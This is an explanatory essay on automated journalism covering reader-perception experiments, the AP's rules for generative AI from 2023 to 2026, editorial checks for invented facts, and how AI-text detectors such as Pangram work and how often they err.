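Christer Clerwall of Karlstad University in Sweden published the first test of whether readers could tell the difference, *Enter the Robot Journalist*, in 2014. According to Graefe, Haim and colleagues (2016), in *Readers' perception of computer-generated news*, Clerwall gave each of 46 media students a short article about American football, written by either software or a journalist and shown without a byline. The students rated the article and then guessed who had written it, but they could not reliably identify the author. The software's text scored slightly higher for credibility and the journalist's slightly higher for readability.

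Automated Insights supplied the AP's software, according to Sankin's article *The future of journalism just got a little more robotic*. Its subtitle was "If a robot wrote this article, you wouldn't be able to tell."

Ryan Chittum of the Columbia Journalism Review looked at the two texts and was unimpressed. The software's text was a 192-word recap of a game between San Diego and Kansas City. The journalist's text was 143 words from a *Los Angeles Times* analysis of three struggling quarterbacks, with the subheading pasted into the body by mistake. The passage Chittum quotes is about the quarterbacks, although Sankin wrote that both articles were about the same game. The students were also reading in a second or third language about a sport few Swedes know.

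The sample was small too, as Clerwall acknowledged. If 46 people guess at random, about 23 will be right. At least 31 (67 percent) would have to be right before a statistician would normally rule out luck. If readers in general could identify the author 60 percent of the time, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it about four times in five. Clerwall's result is therefore compatible with readers having a modest ability to tell the difference.

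### Guessing the author and rating the text

While preparing a larger experiment, Graefe and colleagues showed nine master's students human-written and automated versions of the same news and asked which ones a computer had written. The students were right about half the time, no better than guessing, but nine people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

In the main experiment, in December 2014, 986 German readers rated two articles each, one about a second-division football match and one about a carmaker's shares. Journalists at popular German websites had written one version of each article, and software from the Fraunhofer Institute had written the other. The researchers did not ask readers to guess whether a person or a computer had written what they read. They varied the byline separately from the text, so some people read a journalist's article labelled as a computer's, and others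 the reverse. This let the researchers measure the effects of the text and the label independently.

The table gives both effects as correlations, where 0 means no effect and 1 means the text or the label completely determined the rating.

| Rating | Effect of the text | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 0.20, in favour of the software | 0.05, in favour of "journalist" |
| Readability | 0.27, in favour of the journalist | 0.11, in favour of "journalist" |
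| Expertise | 0.10, in favour of the software | no significant effect |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that it accounts for. For readability, that share is about 7 percent for the text and 1 percent for the label, so the text mattered more than the byline, though neither mattered very much.

These ratings don't establish whether readers could recognise machine-written articles, though people often treat them as evidence of it. A reader may find an automated match report dull but assume a person wrote it. Another may recognise an AP earnings story as automated and still rate it highly because it has the figures she wanted. When the labels were true, the German readers scored the journalists' writing 2.9 out of 5 for readability and the software's 2.2, but this doesn't show that they could have identified the software's articles without labels.

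Van der Kaa and Krahmer (2014), in *Journalist versus news consumer*, tested only the effect of labels. Their participants were 232 Dutch speakers, 64 of them journalists. Software had written every text, but half of the versions stated on each page that a journalist was the author. The ordinary readers gave both versions similar ratings. The journalists rated the supposed journalist's trustworthiness at 2.48 out of 5 and the computer's at 2.00. Several left remarks such as "This is actually not bad for a computer."

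That remark suggests why ordinary readers might have been so even-handed, though a finding by Graefe and colleagues counts against the explanation. Readers may have expected little of a computer, so that pleasant surprise made up for any prejudice. A journalist's article should then score higher when readers believe a computer wrote it, but in their study such articles scored lower.

### The 2020 meta-analysis

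Graefe and Bohlken (2020), in *Automated Journalism*, combined the results of twelve experiments with 4,473 participants in Europe, Asia and the United States. They left out Clerwall's experiment because it did not report effect sizes. The combined outcomes were ratings, so the meta-analysis cannot show whether readers recognise automated news.

They measured the gap between human and automated news in standard deviations, the typical spread of individual ratings around the average. Overall, they found no gap in credibility, but human writing scored 0.5 higher for quality and 2.8 higher for readability. The results look quite different when the label and the text are separated. Positive numbers in this table favour human authorship.

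| Rating | Same text, different label | Different text, no label | Different text, true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Quality | 0.3 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Readability | 1.8 | 3.8 | 5.1 |

In the first column, people preferred a text when they thought a person had written it. In the second, they also preferred human writing, except on credibility, when nobody told them who the author was. Graefe and Bohlken thought the human articles in those comparisons might simply have been better, and refused to draw practical conclusions from them. In the last column, automated news was rated higher on credibility and quality even though readers knew what it was. But those comparisons changed both the text and the label, so they can't show which was responsible.

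The readability figures are too large to believe. Only five experiments measured readability, including the German one with 986 readers. Its results work out at about 0.6 standard deviations for the text and 0.2 for the label, compared with 3.8 and 1.8 in the table. With true labels, its gap was 0.7 points on a five-point scale. For that to equal 5.1 standard deviations, the standard deviation would have to be 0.14 points, which would mean that almost everybody gave the same rating.

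The most likely explanation is a mistake in the calculation. Graefe and Bohlken collected both standard deviations and standard errors from the original papers. Standard errors are much smaller, so using them in place of standard deviations would inflate the results. If that happened, it may have affected the other figures too. The meta-analysis is reasonable evidence about which kind of news people preferred, but weak evidence about how strongly they preferred it.

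### A fairer comparison

A later British experiment avoided the problem of mismatched texts. *Audience reception of news articles made with various levels of automation* describes a survey of 4,734 people, representative of British online news readers by age and gender. The experiment used twelve stories, each in three versions: one written by a journalist, one generated from a template, and one generated from a template and then edited by a journalist. All three versions used the same data, took the same angle and covered the same area. Each person read one article with no author named.

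Readers found the journalists' versions easier to understand than the template ones, but did not like them better. LMU Munich's *AI-generated news is harder to understand* explains that readers thought the automated articles handled numbers badly and used too many difficult or unusual words. They were equally satisfied with the structure and flow of both versions. The "AI-generated" articles in the headline were produced from templates, not by a language model.

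Both complaints are useful because editors can address them. Neil Thurman, who led the project, advised newsrooms to use fewer numbers and explain unfamiliar words.

### Why the automated stories were hard to spot

The human articles in these experiments were not very distinctive. The German readers rated the journalists' writing 2.9, slightly below the middle of the scale. Graefe suggests that reporters on routine subjects, often beginners with many stories to write, end up reciting facts, and that software follows the same conventions. The human-written FedEx story of June 2014 already had most of the features that Wordsmith would reproduce. Clerwall similarly said that the lack of difference could mean the software was doing a good job, the journalist was doing a poor one, or both.

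The choice of subjects also made the software's stories harder to recognise. Readers don't expect a 150-word earnings story to describe the boardroom, so leaving that out doesn't suggest that software wrote it. A profile of a politician would immediately look odd without quotations.

Perhaps the biggest limitation is that each participant read only one or two articles. A single template story can pass for the work of a dull reporter, but the repetition becomes visible when a reader sees more than one. Anyone who read the AP's stories about Inventure Foods and Nexstar together would notice that they share a sentence almost word for word. An editor who handles dozens of these stories every quarter could probably identify them at a glance. Showing people twenty AP earnings stories, half of them automated, would be a much better test of whether readers can learn to tell the difference.

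### Do the results apply to the AP?

None of the recognition tests described here used AP stories. Simmons reprinted an AP story under the heading "Would You Know This Story Was Written by a Robot?", but the research in that article was about share trading and did not test whether readers could tell.

Clerwall's experiment comes closest to testing the AP's stories, since its text was in English and came from the AP's own supplier. But the text was a football recap, written before the AP's editors set their rules for earnings stories. The Dutch texts came from a system described in 2001, and the German ones from software built for a language other than English. Word order, grammar and the conventions of financial news differ enough between German and English that readers' failure to spot a German template is weak evidence that they would miss one of Wordsmith's.

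The British results probably apply better to the AP. City St George's, a university in London, says the automated articles came from RADAR, an agency partly owned by PA Media, and that local papers and other outlets had published them. RADAR, like the AP, was sending template stories in English to news organisations. The complaint about numbers would also apply to the AP, whose automated story about Apple in January 2015 has a dozen amounts and percentages in about 150 words. But investors may want that many figures, whereas the British sample was meant to represent news readers in general.

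One of the twelve experiments in Graefe and Bohlken's meta-analysis did use an AP story, to measure credibility. It had 300 European participants, most of them German. Some read an automated AP report on Facebook's earnings, with the software named as the author. Others read the same report with no author named, a version that an AP reporter had expanded, or an article from *Forbes* by a journalist. The average credibility scores out of 5 were:

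| Version of the Facebook story | Readers | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, software named | 85 | 3.24 |
| Automated, no author named | 80 | 3.45 |
| Automated, expanded by a reporter, both named | 65 | 3.42 |
| Written by a journalist, journalist named | 70 | 3.42 |

Naming the software seems to have lowered the score by 0.21 points, and adding a reporter seems to have restored most of that, but the differences were not statistically significant and may be due to chance. For the basketball stories in the same experiment, the automated version scored higher than the journalist's even when the software was named.

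### Labels in the age of chatbots

Participants in early experiments read news labelled as written by a "computer" or an "algorithm". Newer experiments generally use the label "AI", which may make readers think of a chatbot even if the story came from a template.

The wording of a label can affect readers' trust. In an earlier experiment with 129 people, described in the University of Florida's *People Trust Human Journalists Over Algorithms*, the byline "Automated Insights, Robot Reporter" made a story seem less credible. The AP's disclosure line named the same company but did not mention robots.

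T. Franklin Waddell, who ran that experiment, later ran a larger one, reported in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization* (2025). He gave 820 people a news story attributed to either a person or AI. Some stories were about data and others about divisive subjects. The label made no significant difference to nine of the eleven ratings, but people rated the news as more authentic and more trustworthy when it was attributed to a person.

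Even those two results are uncertain. With eleven independent ratings and the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce two or more significant results about one time in ten. The ratings were not independent, since someone who finds a story credible will probably trust it too, so the actual probability is hard to work out. Waddell also found that the effect varied with the questions used to measure the same thing.

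Wang et al. reviewed 30 experiments and found that attributing news to a machine slightly reduced its credibility. The attribution had no overall effect on how people evaluated the news, but it lowered their evaluations when the subject was social or political, and when a machine really had written the text. This last finding fits the view of James Kotecki of Automated Insights, whom Graefe interviewed, that readers who know a story is automated look for signs of it. They would find more signs in a story that really was automated.

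It is less clear how many people notice labels outside an experiment. Waddell points out that some earlier studies did not report whether participants could remember the named author. When those studies found no effect, readers may have been indifferent to the label or may never have seen it. Waddell therefore gave some participants instructions that drew attention to the author.

News sites don't give such instructions. Van der Kaa and Krahmer put their label on every page, and the experiment with the Facebook story named the author at the top and described the author again at the end. The AP's disclosure appeared once, below the story, where many readers would never reach it. It was therefore probably less useful as a disclosure and affected trust less than the labels in these experiments did.

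Some readers draw their own conclusions about AI's role, whatever the label says. Lennon (2024) reports that 269 people in research at the University of Kansas each read one of five versions of an article. The versions had different bylines, and participants then estimated what percentage of the work AI had done. The University of Kansas' *Study finds readers trust news less when AI is involved* reports that the higher their estimate, the less credible they found the article. "People will fill in the gaps on what they thought it did," said Alyssa Appelman, one of the researchers.

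People may have distrusted the article because they suspected AI was involved, or they may have found it unconvincing first and then decided that AI had written more of it. A publisher would need to know which, because a clearer label would help only in the first case.

### The publisher's dilemma

A publisher may lose some trust by labelling its automated stories, but omitting the label keeps that trust by leaving readers with a false impression. Graefe and Bohlken recognised that their findings might encourage publishers to omit the label. Graefe and colleagues worried that publishers might go further and put human names on automated articles. They argued that publishers should commit to stating truthfully who created an article.

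The argument for not labelling machine-written stories depends on how much a label reduces trust, and the best evidence is that it does so only slightly. The label accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in the German readability ratings and less of the variation in the credibility ratings. Most of Waddell's ratings did not change. Outside the laboratory, the AP's earnings stories increased trading in the companies' shares even though they carried a disclosure line. If small investors were behind the increase, as the researchers believed, the line did not stop them from using the stories.

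Publishers that don't label machine-written articles may also lose readers' trust if readers find out later. The experiments described here did not measure this effect. They compared people who saw one label with people who saw another or none, and no participants learned partway through that a byline they had trusted was false. An honest label that slightly reduces trust could still be worthwhile if later discovery would reduce it more.

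Publishers have less commercial reason to label automated stories if their competitors don't. A website that carries the AP's automated story with its disclosure line may look less trustworthy than one that runs a similar story without it, even though the second site is less honest. Each publisher therefore has a reason to wait for the others to use labels first.

One possible remedy is to tell readers what people contributed. In the Reuters Institute's 2024 survey, 23 percent of Americans were comfortable with news produced mostly by AI with some human oversight, while 42 percent were comfortable with news produced mainly by humans with some help from AI. The figures for Europeans were 15 and 33 percent. The Kansas researchers also found that readers considered news more trustworthy if they thought people had contributed to it. But these questions were about who did the work, not whether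 a more detailed label would change anyone's mind. The Facebook experiment came closer to testing that by naming both the software and the reporter, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AP could have used such a label honestly only for the 300 or so companies whose stories its journalists reviewed or expanded. For the thousands of others, editors wrote the rules and analysts entered the figures, but nobody read the stories before they went out.

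## The AP's rules for language models from 2023 to 2026

The AP has been much stricter with language models than it was with automated earnings stories. Its editors read every automated earnings story for about three months, then let most go out unread. In July 2026, almost three years after the AP published its first rules for ChatGPT, it still required a journalist to review everything AI produced.

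### The OpenAI licence

In July 2023, a month before issuing its first rules for language models, the AP agreed to license stories from its archive to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, for training its models. *How the Associated Press Built its AI Strategy Without Breaking Trust*, a newsletter article based on an interview with the AP's Troy Thibodeaux, says the deal was for two years and covered part of a text archive going back to 1985. The AP also got access to OpenAI's technology and expertise. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in the article, the AP could change its terms if another publisher later got a better deal. This was a sensible precaution, since the AP was selling before the market had established prices.

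A two-year term would have ended in July 2025. Thibodeaux, the AP's director of products and services, said the deal was for "a limited time", with "some continuing agreements". These details may be slightly less reliable because the article's author used a language model for extra research and the first draft.

By mid-2023 the AP had probably published more than 100,000 automated earnings stories. If the part of the archive licensed to OpenAI included these stories, OpenAI trained its models partly on text generated by Wordsmith.

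### August 2023: nothing publishable

The AP published its rules on 16 August 2023. In *Standards around generative AI*, Barrett told staff they could experiment with ChatGPT but not use it to create publishable content. They had to treat anything a generative AI tool produced as "unvetted source material", so a reporter could follow up a claim from ChatGPT but had to confirm it elsewhere.

The rules for pictures and sound were stricter. Staff could not use AI to add or remove anything in a photo, video or audio recording. They could distribute an AI-generated image only if it was the subject of a story, and the caption had to label it. Barrett also urged staff to keep confidential information out of AI tools and to check that material from outside the AP was free of AI-generated content. If they had any doubt that something was authentic, they were not to use it.

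Despite the ban on publishable content, AI could, for example, help editors put together the digests of upcoming stories that the AP sends to subscribers (Bauder, 2023, *AP creates AI guidelines, forbidding staff to use it to create publishable*). Those digests go to newsrooms, so a mistake in one would mislead an editor before it misled a reader.

The main worry was hallucination, when a model produces an invented fact as fluently as a true one. Poynter (2023) lists it among the guidelines' warnings, along with disinformation and loss of privacy. Barrett, the AP's vice president for news standards, told Bauder that a decade of automated earnings and sports stories had been important experience, but that "we still want to enter this new phase cautiously".

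Barrett expected to update the guidance every three months, which would have meant about eleven updates by July 2026. Thibodeaux later described monthly reviews and a six-month cycle. The AP has announced changes publicly much less often than either timetable suggests.

### Objections from staff and customers

Thibodeaux met resistance when he began introducing language models. Newsroom staff worried about their jobs, and AI was already an issue in the AP's contract talks with the News Media Guild. The union's president at the time, Vin Cherwoo, told Bauder that the guild was "encouraged by some provisions" of the 2023 rules and had questions about others.

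Customers wanted "nothing that AI has touched" in their feeds, according to Thibodeaux. Aimee Rinehart, who manages AI products at the AP, said in March 2025 that many of the businesses it serves still did not want generative AI in the news it sent them, "so we have to listen to that".

Taken literally, the customers' demand would have ruled out the earnings stories, which Bauder's AP article calls a simpler form of artificial intelligence. Customers had been running those stories for nine years, so they presumably meant language models. Some publishers also had their own bans on AI-written stories. Nicholas Carlson, then the editor-in-chief of Insider, had told staff, "Your stories must be completely written by you." AI-written copy from the wire would get around a rule like that without any of the publication's staff breaking it.

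The AP responded with two firm limits: no generated images, and no content to customers without a journalist's review.

### Translations, summaries and headlines

The AP then relaxed its ban on using language models to produce publishable content for three uses. *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards* lists translations of AP stories into Spanish, summaries of finished stories, and suggested headlines. Each had to start from an AP journalist's work, and an AP journalist had to edit the result before publication. Someone on the Spanish-language translation staff had to edit the translations.

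The announcement is undated. The AP's *Updates to generative AI standards* introduces the same change on the agency's blog. The blog lists that post above the release of local news tools from a project that ended in 2023, so the change probably came in late 2023 or 2024.

The AP promised a label only for translations, because they "can represent a considerable change to a story". It did not label AI summaries and headlines that an editor had read, but it did put a disclosure line on earnings stories that were produced from templates and that nobody had read before publication.

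The AP's experiments soon went beyond these three uses. By 2025 it had used OpenAI's technology to build an editorial assistant that also drafted updated versions of developing stories. The AP kept the assistant outside the system journalists use to write and publish.

### The July 2026 revision

The AP widened the rules again in July 2026. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) summarises what journalists may now do. The table compares the three versions.

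| | August 2023 | Second version | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Cautious experiments; help with digests | Spanish translations, story summaries and suggested headlines | Early-stage research, translation, transcription, document summaries, story summaries, headlines, grammar, spelling and search optimisation |
| Main limits | No publishable content from ChatGPT; no altering of photos, video or audio | Content must begin with an AP journalist's work | AI cannot replace original reporting, source verification, fact-checking or editorial judgement |
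| Review | Treat output as unvetted source material | A journalist edits before publication | A journalist reviews all output |
| Labels | AI images that are the subject of a story | Translations | No change reported |

The AP's July announcement is titled *AP updates newsroom standards for artificial intelligence*. Patrick White (2026), in *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI*, included it in a media round-up dated 19 October. The round-up uses the July announcement's title, so it was almost certainly a late listing rather than a report of a second revision.

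Much of the revision updated the rules to match what the AP was already doing. Between 2021 and 2023 it developed five free tools with local newsrooms, one of which transcribes recordings of public meetings and sends keywords to the reporter. One local reporter had told the AP about covering four school districts, two of which held meetings at the same time. In early 2025 AP reporters used a similar system to search more than 100 podcast appearances by Kash Patel, then the nominee for director of the FBI. The AP credited the tool's developer, Ernest Kung, at the end of the resulting story. In March it used AI to summarise newly released files on the assassination of President Kennedy.

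The AP's rule that "a journalist reviews all output" makes sense only if it is limited to generative AI. The AP also calls its automated earnings stories AI, and it was still publishing them in August 2026, apparently without a journalist reading them first.

European law gives publishers another reason to review AI text. From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act requires them to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, according to the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*. The Act exempts text that has had human review or editorial control, if someone holds editorial responsibility for it. An AI translation edited by AP staff would probably qualify, so the AP's promise to label translations, if it still stands, goes further than the EU requires.

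### Local Lede

Local Lede, the AP's most ambitious local project, monitors more than 430 US federal agencies for decisions that might matter to a particular town. If the environmental regulator fines a company, for example, the system checks whether the fine is large or the company has broken the rules before, and where its headquarters and workers are. It then sends newsrooms in the area a tip with phone numbers for follow-up calls, but does not write the story.

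The project grew from five pilot newsrooms to ten states, but Thibodeaux acknowledged that the system was not yet good enough at judging what is newsworthy, that small markets got too little truly local material, and that many newsrooms had nobody to make the phone calls. "What they really want is something they can publish," he said, and he thought it possible that the project "won't live on".

In 2014 the AP gave small papers ready-to-run stories about nearby companies. A tip is safer than a finished story because a local reporter has to check it before it becomes news, but the newsrooms that most need the help are the least able to check tips.

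### The 2026 Stylebook

The AP's standards govern how its own staff use AI, while the *AP Stylebook* guides journalists everywhere on how to write about it. According to the Associated Press, the book's first AI guidance, in August 2023, came with ten key terms, including "training data" and "algorithmic bias". Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, reports that the 58th edition, released in May 2026, has a longer AI chapter. New entries cover "AI agent", a system that acts autonomously on someone's behalf, and "AI slop", low-quality content mass-produced with AI. The book advises writers to avoid the term "vibe coding", slang for programming with AI tools, except in quotations.

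Other newsrooms have borrowed from the AP's standards as well as its style. Columbia Journalism Review's *How to develop AI guidelines* lists them among the models that publishers used when writing their own. But the borrowed rules may be hard to apply. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism*, a research review, found that newsroom policies generally call for transparency and for human supervision and verification, but few turn these priorities into working procedures.

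The AP's published rules have the same weakness, because they require an editor to vet a summary and edit it "as necessary" without explaining how closely to compare it with the story. A vague policy can still appear to work because people can follow it without the exact rules that Wordsmith needed to run.

### Why the review rules differ

The AP lets software publish thousands of stories about company profits without human review but requires review of any headline a language model suggests, which can seem backwards at first.

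The difference makes sense because an editor learns more from checking the earnings stories than from checking a language model's. In the earnings stories, a company's results could combine in only 36 basic ways, so an editor could invent a company for each combination and read all 36 stories. If the sentences were right, they would be right for every real company that fit one of those combinations and had good data. An editor can't make such a list for a language model, because it writes each story afresh.

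Spot checks are also worth less with a language model. Suppose it writes 4,000 stories and an editor reads 50 at random without finding an error. If 6 percent of all the stories contained one, a sample of 50 would still come up clean about one time in twenty:

> 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

So the editor could not confidently rule out 240 bad stories, and would not know which ones they were. A sample of template stories can also miss a rare fault, as the Netflix error showed, but once someone reports one case, the AP can look for the others.

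Templates also stay the same until somebody edits them, but the AP's editorial assistant depends on an OpenAI model, which the company can update or replace. If it did, a clean record in spring would be weaker evidence that the output was reliable in autumn. Ole Reissmann, the director of AI at the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, complained to the Reuters Institute about handing journalism to "an AI system we don't control" and then publishing the result under the magazine's name.

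This would explain why none of the three versions of the AP's rules for language models includes a way to move from full review to spot checks, as the AP did with earnings stories.

Cost alone doesn't explain the contrast. The AP evidently trusted its templates enough not to have someone read every earnings story. At three minutes each, reading 4,000 stories would have taken 200 hours a quarter, which is less than half of one full-time job, and automation had saved about three full-time jobs. The work would have come in bursts and slowed publication, but the AP could probably have afforded it.

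### Does review catch invented facts?

Full review protects readers only if editors notice when fluent text is wrong. That depends on what they have to compare it with.

| Use | What the journalist can compare it with | A mistake that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The English story | "Accused of" becomes "guilty of" |
| Story summary | The full story | A qualification disappears |
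| Headline | The full story | A possibility becomes a fact |
| Transcription | The recording | A missing "not" |
| Document summary | The documents, if there is time to read them | An important page is left out |
| Early research | Whatever the journalist can find | A plausible source does not exist |

The second version of the AP's rules permitted only the first three uses in the table. All three start from a finished AP story, so an editor can trace every claim in the output to a sentence in the original. The July 2026 revision allows uses where checking the output is much harder. The Kennedy release, for example, ran to more than 63,000 pages. A reporter can look up any page that an AI summary cites, but finding out what the summary omitted could mean reading the rest. At two minutes a page, that would take about 2,100 hours.

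People may not check the original even when they have it. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school use the term "cognitive surrender" for the habit of deferring to AI instead of thinking a question through. In a 2026 working paper described by the Reuters Institute, they report three studies with 1,372 participants. People adopted AI answers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, and using AI still made them more confident. An editor who is paid to find mistakes may do better than someone seeking help with a question, but the result is a bad sign for any safeguard that relies on people doubting well-written text.

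Editors also get tired. Sannuta Raghu, who heads AI products at the Indian news site Scroll, told the Reuters Institute that staff had to check AI output with a "fine-tooth comb", including material they would otherwise have been comfortable publishing. Scroll now limits how much AI output each person has to review. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who oversees responsible AI at Czech Television, pointed out that it is easy to skip opening the sources a system cites.

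If a language model summarised all of the AP's roughly 2,000 daily text stories and 5 percent of the summaries contained an invented or distorted fact, editors would have 100 faulty summaries to catch each day. If they caught 80 percent, 20 would still go out. That is 1 percent of the total, the error rate Ferrara claimed for the earnings stories. If tired editors caught only half, 50 would go out. The assumed error and detection rates are hypothetical, and today's models may do much better than 5 percent on short summaries. The AP's published rules give no error rate before or after editing, so outsiders cannot tell how many mistakes the editors catch.

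Even a careful editor would miss some faults, because they don't show up in any single text. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, gave the example of a translation system that uses male pronouns too often. One translation with "he" in it looks normal, but the pattern would be obvious in 10,000. The AP's rules require someone to read each item, but this kind of error is hard to find that way, so someone also needs to check for patterns across the whole output.

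### Holding a model to the data

Software can do part of the checking. In section one, a language model added an invented reason, strong demand for cordless drills, to its sentence about the results of the imaginary company Harlow Tool. A simple program could extract the numbers from that sentence and look for each one in the data. It would find both $12.4 million and 62 cents and approve the story, invented drills included. A better program would check every claim:

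| Claim | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Topped forecasts | $0.62 against $0.55 | Supported |
| Second quarter | Second quarter | Supported |
| Earned $12.4 million | $12.4 million | Supported |
| 62 cents a share | $0.62 | Supported |
| Demand for drills lifted sales | Nothing | Hold for an editor |

This would stop the drills, but someone still has to build a program that divides prose into claims and decides which field supports each one. If a second language model does that job, it can make mistakes too, though a claim invented by the first model would get through only if the second model missed it.

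Checking a language model's claims against the data one at a time would not have caught the worst errors in the AP's template-written stories. The wrong forecast in the Netflix story was in the data, so a language model could have repeated it and passed the check. In the FedEx story, the past profit and the forecast were each correct but not comparable, so the check would have approved both.

Strict checking also removes most of the reason for using a language model. If the only input is a line of figures, a story that keeps to them can contain only the information a template would give. The model might make the wording livelier, but Patterson had wanted plain words.

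A model is more useful when it also gets the company's press release, because it can draw on the explanations in the text. With FedEx's release, it could have reported that pension accounting caused most of the loss. But an editor would then have to check the model's prose against the release's prose, and the release is the company's own account of its performance. If Harlow's release credited its results to strong demand for drills, the model could repeat that as fact and pass a check against the source, though a careful reporter would have added "the company said".

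The AP could also use a language model earlier in the process to draft new phrases for the templates. Rule-based software would still choose the phrases and insert the figures. Editors would have to read each phrase only once before it could appear in thousands of stories.

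## Detecting machine-written news with software

If the AP let a language model draft phrases for its templates, outsiders would struggle to tell what had written the stories.

Outsiders have three ways of finding out that a machine wrote a story. The publisher can tell them, they can match the wording to a known template, or they can run the text through a detector, which is software that estimates whether a machine wrote it.

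Of the three, only a declaration lets the publisher state where the data came from, as the AP's disclosure line does. But it only informs readers who see it. Staff at the *Tampa Bay Times* write article templates, which the Swedish company United Robots fills in. According to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay, the paper announced this in a newsletter for subscribers, below an appeal to buy a coffee-table book, so the byline was the only indication other readers had.

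### Matching the template

The sentence that the AP's stories about Inventure Foods and Nexstar share also appears in its FedEx story of 2015. With the details taken out, it reads:

> On a per-share basis, the [place]-based company said it had [profit or loss] of [amount].

Someone looking for the whole template would need a large collection of stories. They would delete exact copies, replace the names, places and figures with blanks, then count the sentences that recur and note their order. In the AP's earnings stories, the order would be much the same as in the FedEx story from section three.

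A rough calculation suggests that the repetition would appear within a single quarter. Section three listed 36 combinations of results and, for the FedEx story, 48 possible wordings. If every combination had 48 wordings, there would be 36 × 48 = 1,728 different stories, apart from the details. The AP was publishing about 3,500 stories a quarter in 2015, so each version would have appeared about twice. Optional paragraphs would add more versions, but some results are much more common than others, which makes repeats more likely. Reporters follow formulas too, but their stories would rarely match word for word through five paragraphs.

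The *New York Times* published a feature in May 2015 about how children's prospects depend on where they grow up. Software adapted the text to the reader's location, using data for 2,478 counties. Nieman Reports found that many readers thought their version was the only one. Anyone who looked up a second county could have seen which sentences stayed the same.

A template match is evidence anyone can check by comparing two stories. It doesn't show whether an editor read the story, and template matching can't detect text from a language model, which has no fixed template.

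### How detectors work

GPTZero, a commercial detector, relies on how predictable a text is, according to Epoch AI, a research group that compared three detectors in June 2026. A language model can give a probability for every next word. After "On a per-share", it would give "basis" a probability close to 1. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a passage is to the model. It is 2 if the model gives every word a probability of 1/2, and 50 if it gives every word 1/50. Language models favour likely words, so their writing tends to have low perplexity. GPTZero also measures how much the predictability varies, since people tend to mix plain sentences with odd ones.

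Pangram, the detector behind most of the recent counts of AI in newspapers, does not use perplexity. It is a neural network that learns from examples:

1. The developers collect writing by people and by language models. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024), the company's founders describe using "synthetic mirrors", which are machine-written counterparts to human texts. These keep the network from relying on differences in subject.
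2. The network learns to tell the two kinds apart.
3. The developers run it on large collections of human writing, look for texts it wrongly flags, add them to the training examples and train it again. Pangram says that the first version was about 99 percent accurate and that several rounds of this brought false positives close to zero.
4. To check a new article, the software scores it passage by passage. Where neighbouring passages get different labels, it scores smaller ones to find the boundary, according to Pangram.
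5. It combines the scores, adjusts them to make false accusations less likely, and gives the article a label.

Developers have to choose the score above which the software labels a text as machine-written. A higher cut-off reduces false positives (human-written texts labelled as machine-written), but the software then misses more machine-written texts.

### Templates and formulaic wire copy

No one appears to have published a controlled test of a current detector on the AP's automated stories, or on similar stories written by people. There are reasons to expect that a detector would miss some of the automated stories and flag some of the human-written ones.

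A detector might miss a Wordsmith story because people wrote every phrase in it. The detector may also have learned from its training data to classify Wordsmith's style as human. Researchers usually treat anything published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as human writing, but by then the AP had been publishing automated stories for eight years, and some of them may be among the "human" examples.

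General-purpose language models can make a similar mistake. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked such models who had written a text and why they thought so. In 9.5 percent of its explanations for human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text was older than language models. The FedEx story from 2015 is also older than language models, but software wrote it.

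AP style could also mislead a detector. *J-Guard* (2023) describes one that treats departures from AP style as a sign of AI. Such a detector could mistake Wordsmith's stories for human writing, because Wordsmith followed AP style more consistently than any reporter.

Earnings stories are so predictable that a detector based on perplexity might flag them even if a person wrote them. Pangram's developers warn in *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) that "templated or automated writing" is more prone to false positives. Calling these flags false implies that template text counts as human. It does under the definitions Desai and colleagues use, since AP editors decided what the stories would say and chose the words. But that doesn't answer a reader who wants to know whether a person wrote a particular story. The next version, Pangram 4, excludes templated writing from its scope,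 according to *Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026).

Some indirect evidence suggests that dry financial prose does not in itself cause many false positives. In *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), Pangram flagged AI text in only 105 of 32,516 analysts' reports from 2023 and 2024. Even if all 105 were mistakes, the false positive rate would be about 0.3 percent. But Pangram is less reliable on short texts, and the AP's recent earnings stories are only about 120 words long.

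A language model might also recognise an AP story because it is familiar with the template. Desai and colleagues found that models can often name a text's author if they were trained on enough of that person's work. The AP's earnings stories have been widely available online for twelve years, so a model may have been trained on enough of them to recognise the template in a single story.

### How often detectors are wrong

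The best detectors now very rarely flag human writing as machine-written. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, tested the detector Pangram on opinion pieces from before ChatGPT. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested it on summaries of scientific papers. The table lists these tests alongside others of various versions of Pangram.

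| Human writing | Texts | Flagged | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News in several languages | 100,199 | about 30 | 0.03% | Masrour and colleagues |
| Newspaper opinion pieces | 5,029 | 5 | 0.10% | Russell and colleagues |
| Scientific abstracts | 5,000 | 1 | 0.02% | *Large Language Model Turnover* |
| English texts of many kinds | 9,687 | 0 | 0% | Desai and colleagues |
| Blogs, fiction and science | 495 | 0 | 0% | Epoch AI |

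Pangram ran the test in the first row itself, and both university-led studies, by Russell and by Desai, had co-authors from the company. Epoch AI tested the detector independently and found no errors in 495 texts, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent. Pangram has also claimed an error rate of 0.001 percent on news, a hundredth of the rate Russell and colleagues found on opinion pieces.

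Other detectors can mistake human writing for machine writing much more often. Originality.ai flagged 19 of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, about 4 percent, as machine-written. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), open-source detectors misclassified up to 78 percent of human text.

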